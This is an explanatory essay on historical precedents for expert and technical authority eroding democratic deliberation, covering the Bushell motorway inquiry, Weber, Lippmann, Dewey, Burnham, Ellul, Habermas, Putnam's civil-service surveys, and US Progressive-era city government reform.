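# Historical precedents for the erosion of democratic deliberation by expert and technical authority

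## What counts as experts displacing democratic deliberation?

Democratic governments depend on specialists. Engineers design their roads, economists forecast their revenues, and software now does some of the work clerks used to do. People have long disagreed about whether this help supports political debate or gradually replaces it, in cases ranging from the reform of American cities a century ago to automated welfare systems and artificial intelligence (AI).

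A parliament might debate whether a bridge is worth the money, vote for it, and then ask engineers how to build it. The engineers know far more about steel and foundations than the members, who will probably accept nearly all of their advice. A roads agency might instead put traffic counts, land prices and an assumed value for an hour of a driver's time into a formula, and build if the result exceeds a fixed number. Residents who would prefer a clinic may write letters, but the agency's procedure has no step at which a letter could affect the decision.

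Both the parliament and the agency used experts' calculations to decide how to build, but the agency also let the calculations determine whether to build.

### The terms

Democratic deliberation is public argument among citizens or their representatives that can change a binding decision. The parliament's debate qualifies because its members could have rejected the bridge.

Technocracy is rule, or a claim to rule, justified by expert knowledge instead of election or consent. A traffic engineer who argues that his agency should choose the bridges because voters don't understand traffic is making a technocratic claim, even if nobody accepts it. In *Architects and Engineers*, the political theorist Alfred Moore (2021) gives the word much the same core meaning, but notes that writers have also applied it to bureaucrats, to elites in general, and even to the belief that policy needs an evidence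 base. He was responding to a book by Jeffrey Friedman, who counts as a technocrat anyone who treats politics as problem-solving, including ordinary voters. Moore worries that a critique of technocracy defined this broadly becomes a critique of more or less all modern democratic politics, a problem the narrower meaning avoids.

Bureaucracy, the subject of a theory by the German sociologist Max Weber, is administration by permanent, trained officials who work in a hierarchy under written rules. An office that issues driving licences is a bureaucracy, but it need not be technocratic, since its clerks claim only to apply rules that a legislature made.

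Elected bodies delegate decisions when they hand them to experts but keep a usable power to set the aims and take the decisions back. For example, a parliament delegates when it lets a bridge authority choose sites within a budget but can rewrite the authority's instructions the next year if members dislike the results. Experts displace democratic deliberation when, after such a transfer, public argument can no longer change the decision in practice, whatever legal powers remain. If members of that parliament kept the right to overrule the authority but could never see its calculations and had no other way to challenge its choices, the authority would have displaced their deliberation.

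Whether the power is "usable" matters a great deal, but it is hard to test. A parliament that never overrules its experts may be content with them or unable to overrule them. The best evidence is an occasion when members did use the power, or when the experts changed course because they expected members to use it.

Discrediting means treating lay or political argument as ignorant or irrational, so that it loses influence even though people keep their legal right to make it. This happens to villagers when they may speak at a hearing about the bridge but the chairman dismisses everything they say as emotion. Jańczuk (2026), in *Threats and Opportunities of Technocracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, summarises political scientist Robert Putnam's older description of the "technocratic mentality", and two of its items fit closely: technocrats think politicians are incompetent to take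 decisions that need technical knowledge, and they attribute most conflict to misinformation. Someone who believes this sees opposing arguments only as mistakes. Discrediting is hard to document because it requires no official decision. *Rethinking Depoliticisation*, a post on the blog of the journal Policy & Politics, separates governmental, societal and discursive ways of taking issues out of politics. It notes that the governmental kind, in which ministers hand decisions to technocrats or arm's-length bodies, gets the most attention in public policy research.

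Contestability is the ability of people outside the expert body to see its reasoning, dispute it and change the result. Residents would have full contestability if they could read the bridge formula, point out that it counts the same lorries twice, and get the agency to cancel the bridge.

### A case near the line

Real cases are less clear-cut than the river example. In November 1972 the British government published draft schemes for two stretches of motorway near Birmingham, parts of the M42 and the M40. One scheme would have cut John Bushell's farmland into four. He and other objectors took their case to a public inquiry, which sat for a hundred working days between June 1973 and January 1974.

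The Department of the Environment defended the roads with traffic forecasts reaching about fifteen years ahead. The forecasting method came from a 1968 manual known as the Red Book. Its main assumptions were that traffic on rural roads would grow at the same rate nearly everywhere in the country, and that growth would slow along an S-shaped curve as car ownership approached saturation. The inspector who ran the inquiry let the objectors bring their own experts to attack the method but did not let them cross-examine the department's witnesses about it.

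Bushell challenged this ruling and lost in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, in *Bushell v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1980). Lord Diplock gave two reasons that are in tension. He thought a local inquiry was the wrong place to argue about a nationwide method, since scores of inspectors would each judge it on whatever evidence happened to come before them. That reason supports delegation, with Parliament keeping the larger question. But he also thought the method so complicated that only an expert could usefully judge it, and he counted himself among the laymen. If that is right, members of Parliament can't usefully judge the method any more than farmers can, so Diplock's position holds up only if Parliament can get expert help of its own.

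Lord Edmund-Davies dissented, writing that facts and expertise "do not become 'policy' merely because a Department of Government relies on them". He pointed out that the inspector had found the roads necessary on the basis of those forecasts.

On 27 February 1980, twenty days after the judgment, Lord Avebury asked in the House of Lords whether the government would change the law so that objectors could challenge forecasting methods. Lord Mowbray and Stourton refused on the government's behalf. He said that inquiries could discuss how the national method applied to a particular place, but that the ordinary layman was not competent to deal with the method itself, and that Parliament was the obvious forum for it. Avebury replied that six sets of forecasts made between 1960 and 1974 had all been far too high. Mowbray did not accept that, though he conceded that forecasters learn from their mistakes.

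The objectors got perhaps half of what the three parts of contestability require. They could see the reasoning, because the department had published it. They could dispute it through their own witnesses but could not question the people who relied on it. They did not get a different result. The department replaced the Red Book method in 1975 with one that predicted slower growth, redid its calculations for the two roads, and concluded that it still needed them. The minister approved the schemes in August 1976 without reopening the inquiry.

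This still does not amount to displacement. The minister remained answerable to Parliament, and approval of a scheme did not oblige anyone to build it. The objectors' evidence also reached a national committee under Sir George Leitch, which criticised the Red Book's methods in 1977. But the objectors had no forum where their criticism of the forecast could decide whether this road went ahead.

### Heavy use of experts is something else

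The number of experts involved is a poor measure of displacement. The bridge parliament might follow its engineers on every technical detail and still make the only decision that its voters care about. Good advice can also strengthen deliberation, because members who know what a bridge costs and who would use it have more to debate. But a small technical contribution can determine a whole decision. After a hundred days of hearings on many subjects, the Midlands inspector concluded that the justification for the motorways ultimately depended on the traffic forecasts.

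It matters who decides which questions count as technical. Moore uses flooding as an example. A householder can treat it as a private problem and build a watertight wall around the property, which sends the water next door, or a town can treat it as a collective problem and build shared defences. Engineers can calculate the effects of either plan, but people cannot settle by calculation whether the problem is private or collective. Moore also distinguishes "engineers", technocrats who solve problems directly, from "architects", who design the rules under which other people solve them. Looking only for experts who serve as ministers would leave out the architects.

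### Deliberation can decay while elections go on

Voting and public argument can each decline without the other. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) tracks them separately. It comes from V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg that scores countries with the help of several thousand experts. V-Dem defines deliberation as public reasoning that motivates political decisions, with governments that respect opposition and counterarguments. Between 2015 and 2025, deliberation got substantially worse in 26 countries and better in 11, while the quality of elections got worse in 22 and better in 7.

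Those totals don't show how many countries lost one and kept the other. The United States is a more direct example of institutions decaying while elections remain stable. Nord and colleagues report that its score for legislative constraints on the executive fell by a third in 2025, while the electoral parts of its democracy stayed stable. Some of that stability comes from the scoring method. V-Dem's steering committee explains that its experts rate election-specific indicators only in election years, so the American figures on those indicators for 2025 describe the 2024 election.

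The report's main themes are censorship, repression of civil society and the concentration of power in the executive, not the influence of experts. Its figures support the point that elections do not guarantee deliberation, but they do not show what part technical authority plays. Writers on "post-democracy" do give it a part. SPERI, a political economy institute in Sheffield, describes their view that hollowed-out elections continue while power lies with corporations and public institutions. V-Dem's measure might miss this, because a government could reason politely in public and respect every critic while leaving the decision to a body that critics cannot influence.

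### Is the shift inevitable?

The inevitability thesis is the claim that complexity or technical progress moves decisions to experts or machines. In its strong form, the shift must happen whatever societies choose. In its weak form, it happens unless people resist. The two forms are easy to confuse, but different evidence counts against each.

Jańczuk comes close to the strong form when she writes that politics now needs advanced strategic reasoning and data analysis, and that this makes the link between AI and technocracy "inextricable". But a need for analysis does not by itself transfer a decision to experts. The bridge parliament also needed advanced calculation, and it kept its vote. Jańczuk herself goes on to discuss ways of bringing expert knowledge into democratic procedures. Whether AI differs from earlier techniques in a way that matters here is a separate question.

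A single counterexample would refute the strong thesis if a society faced similar complexity and had the same technique available, yet kept the decision under political control, or regained that control, and continued to function. Defenders of the thesis can always reply that the shift hasn't happened yet, but that reply is useful only if they also give a date by which it should happen.

The weak thesis is harder to refute. A town that wins a decision back after a long fight is not evidence against it, since the thesis is that a fight is necessary. Counterexamples would be cases where nobody resisted and the decision stayed where it was anyway, or returned because the technique was expensive or wrong, or because officials lost interest. "Resistance" therefore has to mean people acting in order to stop or undo the transfer. If every failure of a technique counts as resistance, no case could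 count against the thesis. The record is also biased, because a computer system that somebody bought and quietly stopped using probably leaves less evidence than a takeover or a revolt.

The weak thesis would also be less plausible if transfers happened only where someone pushed hard for them, since a default should not need much advocacy. Wamsley (2024), in *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation*, cites scholars who see a shift from popular to technocratic rule across Western democracies. In Wamsley's account the shift had advocates, so it is weaker support for a default than it first appears. According to economic theories of the 1970s, policy needed independent technocrats to get around the constraints of democratic government.

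### Four questions for every case

Whether experts have taken over a decision depends on who held it before. Viscount Dilhorne, another of the judges in the House of Lords, had heard that the Midlands inquiry was the first to debate whether a motorway was needed. If so, the objectors sought a new power and failed to get it. But one peer in the UK Parliament's *Road inquiries guidance to inspectors* debate said he remembered local inquiries being free to question the traffic estimates, a freedom he said they had recently lost.

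*Could outsiders dispute the reasoning?* The test is whether anyone outside the expert body ever changed a result, and how. A published method is only partial evidence that outsiders could dispute the reasoning.

*Did the change last?* A technique and the transfer of authority that came with it can last for different lengths of time. The Red Book method lasted seven years, but the rule that kept objectors from cross-examining officials on the national method outlived it. Judges upheld that rule five years after the department had abandoned the method.

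*Did the technique cause the shift, or did someone choose the technique to gain power?* Political scientists use the word depoliticisation for moves that distance a decision from politics. Flinders and Buller (2006), in *Depoliticisation*, complained that the literature lacked clear definitions and set out to classify the tactics politicians use. Burnham (2015), in *Depoliticisation*, argues that those who run the state may gain more control over a contested matter by distancing themselves from it. An expert body can therefore appear to have gained power when it is the minister who set it up who has gained power, or at least escaped blame.

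Motives are hard to prove, and the order of events is often the best evidence. The peer who remembered the freer inquiries suspected that the department had declared its forecasts to be government policy because a critic, John Adams of University College London, had embarrassed it at another motorway inquiry in May 1975. But the department had already used the same argument at the Midlands inquiry, which closed in January 1974, so Adams cannot have given it the idea. It may still have wanted to protect its forecasts from criticism.

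## Why did earlier thinkers expect experts to take over?

People predicted government by experts long before computers existed. Putnam (1977), in *Elite Transformation in Advanced Industrial Societies*, traces the idea to the French writer Henri de Saint-Simon. In the early nineteenth century, Saint-Simon asked his readers to imagine France losing its nobles, ministers and clergy, and then to imagine it losing its leading scientists, engineers and managers instead. He argued that an industrial society could do without the nobles but hardly without the engineers, so he expected experts to take over. Technocracy, an American movement of the 1930s, campaigned on a similar idea.

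Saint-Simon's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise. Weber, in *Bureaucracy*, pointed out that slaves were indispensable wherever an economy ran on slave labour, yet this gave them no power. The argument needs a further step showing how experts get from being necessary to being in charge. Some later writers described a mechanism for this, a process that moves decisions to experts under conditions that people could in principle change. Others mainly observed that experts had been gaining influence and expected this to continue. They might be right, but we can't tell from their argument what would stop the trend.

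### Officials who stay and know more

Weber argued that large states and large firms need trained, specialised administrators because no other arrangement does the work as well. Once such an administration exists, the people it governs can't replace it, because they lack the training and stopping the work would cause chaos. Whoever is nominally in charge is then an amateur dealing with professionals. Weber thought this was true of a king, an elected president, a parliament, and even a people with referendums and the right to remove officials. He added that officials deliberately widen the gap by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret. He concluded that a fully developed bureaucracy always has great, and normally overwhelming, power. For example, when Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of a dilettante.

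Weber did not conclude that officials would end up ruling. He called it an open question whether their power was growing at all in the states where bureaucracy was spreading. An office that nobody can abolish may still serve anyone who gets control of it, and he noted that an occupying army needs to change only the top officials. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck spent years making his ministers dependent on him, and was surprised that they carried on as if nothing had happened when he resigned. But they had done what he wanted while he was in office.

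Weber turned this analysis into a proposal in his 1918 essay *Parliament and Government in Germany under a New Political Order*. He distinguished officials' specialist knowledge, which comes from their training, from official information, the facts of particular cases that reach them only because of the office they hold. He thought the main function of official secrecy was to protect the administration from control.

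Weber's remedy was to give parliamentary committees a right of inquiry. A committee could summon officials, have experts cross-examine them under oath and, if necessary, see the files or inspect things on the spot. The Reichstag, the German parliament, had none of these rights, and Weber thought this condemned it to ignorance as well as amateurism. He didn't expect committees to use the power often, because department heads who knew it existed would give a proper account of themselves without it. The objectors to the Midlands motorways were asking for a limited form of this right when they tried to cross-examine the department about its forecasts.

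Weber did not want politicians to do the officials' work. He thought a senior official should know more than the minister about running the department, but that setting political goals was not a matter of expertise. This is close to delegation rather than displacement, and parliament's right of inquiry keeps its power usable.

Germany adopted the idea. According to *Federal Constitutional Court Defines the Power of Parliamentary Minorities*, a commentary on a 2002 German ruling, both the Weimar and post-war constitutions gave parliament the right to take evidence with powers that normally belong to criminal investigators. Secrecy, one of the conditions in Weber's mechanism, therefore depends partly on law, which legislators can change. The gap in training is harder to remove, though Weber described how earlier rulers coped with it by setting up councils in which experts kept each other in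 check.

His evidence that inquiry works is weaker. He credited British parliamentary committees with much of the integrity of British officials and the political education of the British public, but he did not try to separate the committees' effects from those of other differences between Britain and Germany. He was also more interested in parliaments than in citizens. He believed that a few people always make policy, and he valued committee work partly because it trained leaders.

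Putnam (1973), in *The Political Attitudes of Senior Civil Servants in Western Europe*, still took it almost for granted that officials monopolised much of the information about what was wrong with existing policies and much of the expertise needed to design new ones.

### Can citizens know enough?

Weber thought members of parliament could learn what they needed by questioning officials, but the American journalist Walter Lippmann doubted that voters could do anything similar. In *Public Opinion* (1922), he argued that modern policy deals with a world too large for anyone to know at first hand, so people act on a simplified picture of it, which he called a pseudo-environment. They form this picture from news reports, stereotypes and whatever they have time to notice. He didn't think better newspapers or more conscientious voters could solve this problem, because there is too much to know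 and people have too little time to learn it. He concluded that citizens can't direct policy, and proposed that bureaus of experts collect the facts for the people who do.

In *The Phantom Public* (1925), Walter Lippmann gave the public an even smaller job. When the people handling a problem failed to settle it, the public could step in and back one side based on outward signs, such as which side would submit to open inquiry.

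Lippmann wanted experts to inform decisions but take no part in making them, so his argument was not a defence of rule by experts. He thought that an expert in one field was as much an outsider as anybody else in all the others. He had identified a real constraint, people's limited attention, but it explains only why voters don't govern in detail. Party leaders, newspaper owners or lobbyists could take on that work as well as experts could.

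The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of the diagnosis but rejected government by experts as the remedy. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he argued that the public knows things experts don't, just as the person wearing a shoe knows that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. He also argued that experts who become a separate class lose touch with the people they are supposed to help and acquire interests of their own. Dewey concluded that experts can't know which problems need solving unless the public tells them, and that a government of experts that stopped listening would end up serving the few.

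Dewey argued that people often discover what they need by discussing it with others, as they do before a vote. This was his answer to the objection that an agency could find out people's problems by sending them a questionnaire. A bigger difficulty for him is that people can have problems they don't notice. A family drinking water from lead pipes may notice nothing for years, and needs a chemist to tell them that they have a problem.

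The two men disagreed mainly about what citizens need to know, and less about how much they do know. Lippmann is right that most people can't choose most policies if choosing means understanding their causes and side effects. But they often can if it means judging whether the results are tolerable and whether the government is working on the right problem. A decision about a motorway, for example, needs both a traffic forecast and some account of what the road is for and who will have to live beside it.

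### Burnham's managers

In 1941 the American writer James Burnham, a former Marxist, published *The Managerial Revolution* and a shorter version, *The Theory of the Managerial Revolution* (Burnham, 1941), in the magazine Partisan Review. He opened the magazine version by remarking that nobody had really foreseen the events of the previous decade, and then made some forecasts of his own.

Burnham's argument had three premises. Capitalism was disappearing, because owners were losing control of production. Socialism was not replacing it, because Marxist parties had held office in many countries and had either failed to introduce it or abandoned it. Whoever actually controls production also rules society. He thought executives, technicians, bureaucrats and soldiers now had that control, so he concluded that these "managers" would become the new ruling class. He expected them to abolish private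 property, keep power for themselves, and divide the world into a few giant states.

In *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946), George Orwell worked out when Burnham had written each of his predictions and compared each one with the news at the time.

| When Burnham wrote | What he forecast | What was happening | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Germany would win the war | Germany had just overrun much of Europe | Germany lost in 1945 |
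| 1940 to early 1941 | Germany would not attack the Soviet Union until it had beaten Britain | The two countries had a pact | Germany attacked in June 1941, with Britain undefeated |
| Late 1941 | The Soviet Union was about to split apart | German troops were in the suburbs of Moscow | The Soviet Union survived and won |
| Early 1944 | The Soviet Union would side with Japan to save it from total defeat | The two had just signed a new treaty | The Soviet Union declared war on Japan in August 1945 |
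| Winter 1944–45 | The Soviet Union was within sight of conquering all of Eurasia | Its army was advancing fast in eastern Europe | It stopped well short |

Within five years, Burnham predicted both that Germany would dominate Russia and that Russia would dominate Germany. Orwell wrote that each time, Burnham was predicting "a continuation of the thing that is happening".

Orwell attributed this to power worship, which he thought was common among intellectuals and made whoever was winning look invincible. His evidence is weak and includes an opinion poll he had only imagined. The dates are much better evidence, but they support the narrower charge that Burnham was extending trends. Orwell said the errors did not disprove Burnham's theory. He thought Burnham had probably been more right than wrong about the recent past, since power had been drifting towards small groups for fifty years. Orwell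 also extended trends himself, describing capitalism as "now obviously doomed".

He also argued that Germany lost largely because it was undemocratic. Attacking the Soviet Union while Britain was still fighting and the United States was arming was, he thought, the kind of blunder a government makes when public opinion has no power. Burnham had already conceded in his next book that free speech might have saved the Germans from some of their strategic errors. The argument matters for any forecast that closed expert rule will spread because it works better, though one war can't establish a general rule and democracies make terrible mistakes too.

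In Burnham's theory, shareholders lose touch with the business as firms grow, and salaried managers make the decisions. But managers who control a factory don't necessarily rule the state. Some of Burnham's critics said that party chiefs, not managers, held power in the Soviet Union. Orwell called Burnham's error secondary, because he cared whether oligarchy was coming, not what to call the oligarchs. The error is serious for a theory of expert rule, since party chiefs don't owe their position to technical knowledge.

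In *Democracy in the Age of AI*, Kierse (2025) extends Burnham's argument, claiming that managers can escape responsibility for refusing a benefit or a loan by blaming an algorithm. Burnham did not describe this mechanism, and it is plausible, but Kierse supports it with a handful of examples and does not measure how often it happens.

### Technique without a ruler

Unlike Burnham, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul thought that nobody would be in charge. In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, he used the word "technique" for any method that people adopt rationally for its efficiency, in administration and propaganda as much as in engineering. He assumed that people can rank the methods in any field by efficiency, that those who refuse the best one lose out to those who adopt it, and that each new technique creates problems that only more technique can solve. He concluded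 that nobody really chooses between two methods once their efficiency has been calculated, just as nobody decides that four is more than three. In his view, politicians merely ratify the result, and technicians are no freer than they are.

Competition can force people to adopt a technique, since an army that turns down a better gun may lose the war. But it does so only where rivals want the same thing and the loser suffers for choosing badly. Three and four can be compared directly because both are numbers, but a council choosing between a bridge and a clinic first has to decide how to compare them. The roads agency's formula could rank projects only because someone had already put a price on an hour of a driver's time. Ellul's argument also becomes circular if "efficient" just means whatever people adopted.

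Ellul's position in his foreword to the 1964 American edition is the weak inevitability thesis, although he sounds like a believer in the strong one. He wrote that things would go as he described if people gave up responsibility for their own values.

### Habermas's three models

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas asked what politicians would have left to decide. In his 1960s essay *The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion*, he described three models of how experts and politicians relate.

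Habermas traced the decisionist model to Weber, who wrote in the preface to his 1918 essay that science cannot decide people's ultimate positions. Experts supply the facts and the means, and politicians choose the ends by an act of will that nobody can fully justify with reasons. In this model, citizens may pick their leaders but have little to add, because there isn't much to argue about when ends are a matter of will. Habermas objected that ends and means can't be separated so neatly. Members of a parliament who want a bridge may decide they would prefer a ferry once the engineers explain what the bridge will cost and what it will do to the riverbank. They can give reasons for this change in what they want.

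In the technocratic model, which Habermas associated with the German sociologist Helmut Schelsky, the politician becomes dependent on the expert. Science has supposedly advanced so far that it can identify the best course, and the politician carries out what the facts require. Ellul's picture is very similar. Habermas rejected the model, arguing that the apparent necessity of technical progress hides the interests of the people who decide which techniques to develop, and that no amount of technical knowledge can answer the practical question of how people want to live.

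Habermas preferred a pragmatist model, taken from Dewey, in which experts and politicians question each other continually, so that people's needs guide research and new techniques change what people think they need. In a democracy, the public has to take part as well. He doubted that the conditions for this existed, because of military secrecy, specialisation, and a public that had largely lost the habit of political discussion.

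Habermas gave good reasons to think that the technocratic model is mistaken about what experts can know, but this doesn't make technocracy unlikely. Governments often act on mistaken theories, and an agency can treat a value judgement as a calculation for years if nobody with power objects.

### Putnam asks the officials

By the 1970s writers had been arguing about technocrats for over a century, but hardly anyone had checked whether technically trained officials thought as the theory predicted. Putnam could check this because in 1970 and 1971 he had interviewed about 100 senior civil servants in each of Britain, Germany and Italy, most of them chosen at random from the top two grades of the domestic ministries. About one in six had a background in natural science or technology, and about one in five in social science, mainly economics. Most of the others had studied law or, in Britain, subjects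 such as history and classics.

The "technocratic mentality" that Jańczuk summarises was Putnam's digest of this literature, and he set it out as six claims. Technocrats were supposed to

- see their own role as apolitical
- distrust politicians and political institutions
- dislike the openness and equality of democracy
- regard social conflict as misguided or contrived
- judge policies by whether they work and not by ideology or morals
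- care more about growth than about fair distribution.

He tested these with questionnaires and long interviews. One set of questions measured tolerance of parties, interest groups and politicians, and another measured elitism, for instance by asking whether ordinary citizens should have more control over government. He also asked what kind of society the officials wanted for their children and grandchildren. Two coders rated each interview without knowing what the official had studied.

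The natural scientists and engineers fitted the description fairly well in all three countries. They were more wary of politicians and more doubtful about political equality than their colleagues. Over half saw no similarity between a politician's role and a civil servant's. German civil servants could take part in party politics, and about a third belonged to a party, but only one in eleven of the natural scientists belonged to one, and none was active. A doctor who had become an administrator told Putnam that social conflict was "pathological" and that a bit of good will could overcome it.

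Social scientists in Britain and Germany were nearly the opposite. They enjoyed politics, accepted that officials share in making policy, and were less elitist than any other group in the study. One economist said conflict was unavoidable and even useful. Italian social scientists didn't follow this pattern, possibly because most of them had actually studied commerce.

These findings weaken any theory that, like Burnham's, treats experts as a single class with a single outlook. Putnam thought that government by natural scientists might well be more remote and less responsive, but that government by social scientists probably would not be. He also found no sign that technically trained officials usually agree about policy. They may all want "rationality" to replace politics and still disagree about which policy is rational. Natural scientists who dislike politics are often bad at it, which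 limits their power wherever officials have to defend a policy in public.

Putnam's groups were small. He had eight Italian natural scientists, and he had to draw a separate sample of British specialists to get enough of them. He argued that the same pattern appeared in three countries, which is a reasonable defence for the natural scientists, but for the social scientists there were only two countries. Many of the German social scientists were Social Democrats whom Willy Brandt's government had brought in to carry out reforms, so their politics may explain their answers better than their degrees do. Putnam also speculated that economics, as it grew more rigorous, might be producing and attracting people more like the natural scientists, but he found no difference between older and younger officials to support this.

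Putnam also measured officials' outlook rather than their power, and an official can despise politicians and still do as they say. He did have evidence that technical credentials were becoming more common at the top. Among senior members of American administrations, law degrees outnumbered doctorates by seven to one in 1930 and by less than two to one in 1970. But that is a trend in who gets the jobs, and he admitted that evidence on whether power had shifted was less systematic. Researchers who studied government computing later tested that question more directly.

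Perhaps the most revealing remark in the interviews came from a lawyer, who complained that ministers have different goals from the permanent staff. He said the most he and his colleagues could do was reflect that this minister wouldn't be there very long, and that if they didn't work too fast, another would soon arrive who might think differently. Weber would have recognised this tactic, which depends on outlasting the minister and can be used by a lawyer as well as an engineer.

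## What happened when American reformers and engineers tried to replace politics?

The officials Putnam interviewed had to work with whatever politicians the voters sent them. In the United States, two groups tried to change this. From about 1900, reformers rewrote the rules for choosing and running city governments, and many cities still use those rules. In 1932 a group in New York proposed abolishing both money and elected government and putting engineers in charge, an idea that was famous for about six months.

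### The case against the machines

In 1900 most American cities had a mayor and a council whose members usually each represented a single ward, or district. Party organisations, which their opponents called machines, won the wards by trading jobs and favours for votes. The journalist Lincoln Steffens (1904), in *The Shame of the Cities*, described the bribery that accompanied this trade in Pittsburgh, St Louis and elsewhere.

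The reformers had a good case. Cities were growing faster than their services, and residents lived with fires, disease and dirty water. *When Progressives Took Power* (Carreri, Payson and Thompson, 2023) summarises research showing that political machines often favoured one ethnic group, usually the Irish, and did little about dangerous housing and workplaces. Councillors also traded votes, backing a sewer in one ward in return for a street in another, and reformers thought this raised costs. A resident who got a job from a ward boss had some influence, but hardly through public argument. Still, the ward councillor was a neighbour, and people could complain to him about the things they knew best.

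### How the new rules worked

The first new design for city government followed a hurricane in 1900 that destroyed Galveston, Texas, and, as a Macmillan history textbook recounts, disabled its government. *The Politics of Reform in Municipal Government in the Progressive Era* (Hays, 1964) reports that the city's businessmen had already tried and failed to get an efficient government through elections. They then backed a commission dominated by state appointees. In 1903 the courts made Galveston elect its commissioners.

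Other cities copied the plan, usually with elected commissioners. *The Insulation of Local Governance from Black Electoral Power* (Grumbach, Mickey and Ziblatt, 2024) says that voters chose three to seven commissioners, who each ran a department such as sanitation and together served as the council. This left nobody outside the departments to question them. The sanitation commissioner voted on his own department's budget, alongside colleagues who wanted his vote for theirs.

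Dayton, Ohio, added an appointed manager after a flood in 1913. John Patterson, who ran the National Cash Register Company and was the city's largest employer, had taken charge of the relief work. He wanted the city run by men "skilled in business management and social science". Under the new charter, voters elected five commissioners, who hired a professional to run the administration. Such a manager usually handled the budget and hired staff, within limits set by the council. He had no fixed term, and the council, but not the voters, could dismiss him at any time. Nearly half of the managers who answered a survey in the 1930s had engineering degrees.

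A council that hires a manager is delegating, since it still sets the aims and can dismiss him. The new election rules mattered more because they affected who sat on the council.

Most reformed cities elected the whole council citywide. Suppose mill workers are the majority in three of a city's nine wards. If each ward elects one member, the workers can win three seats. If every voter votes for all nine members, and people vote along the same lines as before, the workers win none. Citywide candidates also need to be known in parts of the city where they have never lived, which is easier for a banker than for a grocer. And a promise to pave one street helps a candidate less, because it matters to voters in only one ward. Reformers wanted campaigns to change in this way because they thought council members should consider the city as a whole.

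Nonpartisan ballots omitted party names and, in Rochester, New York, party emblems too. Voters who read little English, or who hadn't followed the race, lost their simplest guide to what a candidate stood for. Parties had less reason to get their supporters to the polls.

Reformers also moved city elections to different dates from national ones. They claimed that voters would then judge local issues without thinking of national parties, according to the political scientist Sarah Anzia, quoted by the Manhattan Institute. The change also meant that people had to make a separate trip to vote on city matters.

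### Who wanted reform?

Hays looked up the 745 members of Pittsburgh's two main reform groups, the Civic Club and the Voters' League. Sixty-five per cent appeared in upper-class directories that listed only 2 per cent of the city's families. About half were bankers, company officials or their wives, and the rest were professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers. Earlier historians had mostly accepted the reformers' account that the public had risen against corruption, or had called reform a middle-class movement without checking whether its opponents were middle-class too.

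Just before the reform, only 24 per cent of Pittsburgh's 387 council and school board members had occupations like the reformers'. Two-thirds were clerks, manual workers, or small businessmen such as grocers and saloonkeepers. In 1911 the state legislature, without asking the city's voters, replaced the 27 ward councillors with nine councillors for the whole city and set up a citywide school board of fifteen. Nineteen of the 24 new members were businessmen or doctors, and two were union officials, in seats unofficially set aside for labour.

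Hays treated these numbers as a measure of the effect of citywide representation, but the governor had appointed the first council and judges had appointed the school board. The numbers therefore reflect the preferences of a governor and some judges, and Pittsburgh's voters might have chosen differently.

In Des Moines, Iowa, a business club ran the campaign for commission government and won a narrow vote in June 1907, with the richer wards in favour and the poorer ones against. Its committee then put up a list of businessmen for the five citywide seats. One businessman told a labour audience that this list represented labour "better than you do yourself". In March 1908 voters elected all of the opposing candidates. Citywide elections therefore did not guarantee a government of businessmen, although Carreri and colleagues cite later studies finding that citywide seats and nonpartisan ballots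 brought more people from elite occupations onto councils.

The reformers also questioned some candidates' competence. In a 1911 pamphlet on school board candidates, the Voters' League wrote that labourers, clerks and small shopkeepers, however honest, lacked the education and business training to run a school system. This is a clear case of discrediting, because a grocer could still stand for the board, but the League had judged him unfit before hearing his views on schools.

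Hays also argued that businessmen used bribery to get what they couldn't win at elections, because workers and small traders held much of the formal power in the cities. In his account, bribery was expensive and unreliable, and reform offered businessmen more direct control. This is plausible, but Hays did not show that the people who joined the Civic Club had been paying the bribes.

He also saw the movement as part of a wider shift, in which the decision-making that comes with science and technology was gaining on representative government. This sounds like a claim that the shift was inevitable, but his own evidence does not fit that well. If it were inevitable, the largest cities should have changed first, because they had the most complicated services to run. But most of them kept elected mayors and some form of ward representation, because business groups found it hard to organise a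 campaign across such a large and varied population. Grumbach and colleagues add that since the 1980s, cities with elected mayors have hired more technical experts and given them more power while keeping the mayor.

### Fewer voters, much the same budgets

To estimate how reform affected residents between 1900 and 1940, Carreri and colleagues compared cities that adopted commission or manager government, before and after the change, with cities that never adopted either. Because cities don't reform at random, they gave more weight to unreformed cities whose earlier record matched that of the reformed ones. They found that reform lowered turnout by about 2.0 percentage points in congressional elections and 2.2 points in presidential elections, where average turnout was 49 and 55 per cent respectively. Without the weighting, the estimated drops would have been about 65 and 48 per cent larger.

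The turnout figures cover whole counties, because Carreri and colleagues could not get them for anything smaller. If a city had half of its county's voters, and turnout elsewhere in the county stayed the same, a two-point drop in the county would mean a four-point drop in the city. The figures are also for national elections, so they don't measure turnout in city elections, where a manager or a nonpartisan ballot should matter most.

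Low turnout may also have led to reform. Grumbach and colleagues describe work by Amy Bridges and Richard Kronick, who found that cities with lower turnout in 1908 were much more likely to have a manager by 1934. In their account, reformers won mainly in the South and West, where they had first changed voting rules in ways that kept working-class people from the polls. The weighting should deal with some of this problem, but it can't separate the effect of having a manager from that of the voting rules that often came with one. Carreri and colleagues themselves suggest that stricter registration and literacy requirements may explain the drop.

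More recent evidence doesn't isolate the manager's effect either. For *Municipal Institutions and Voter Turnout in Local Elections*, Hajnal and Lewis (2003) surveyed city clerks in California and got usable turnout figures from 350 cities. They urge caution about their result for managers, because 97 per cent of the cities had one. Election dates varied much more. The research institute PPIC, summarising the same survey, reports that turnout was nearly 36 per cent higher where city elections coincided with presidential ones than where cities voted alone. Cities that choose the national date may differ in other ways, but it makes sense that more people vote in city elections when they are already at the polls. The reform with the clearest effect on turnout was therefore a change of election date, which gave no power to experts.

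Reformed cities spent about as much as before. Among the 136 cities for which Carreri and colleagues had budgets, total spending rose by about 2 per cent after reform, too little to distinguish from no change. Sahn (2023), in *Reform Reconsidered*, also found no change in total spending or revenue between 1900 and 1934, although cities that insulated their administration from elections did spend more on building and equipment. City totals can hide changes in who benefited, since a council could move a sewer from a poor ward to a rich one without changing its budget.

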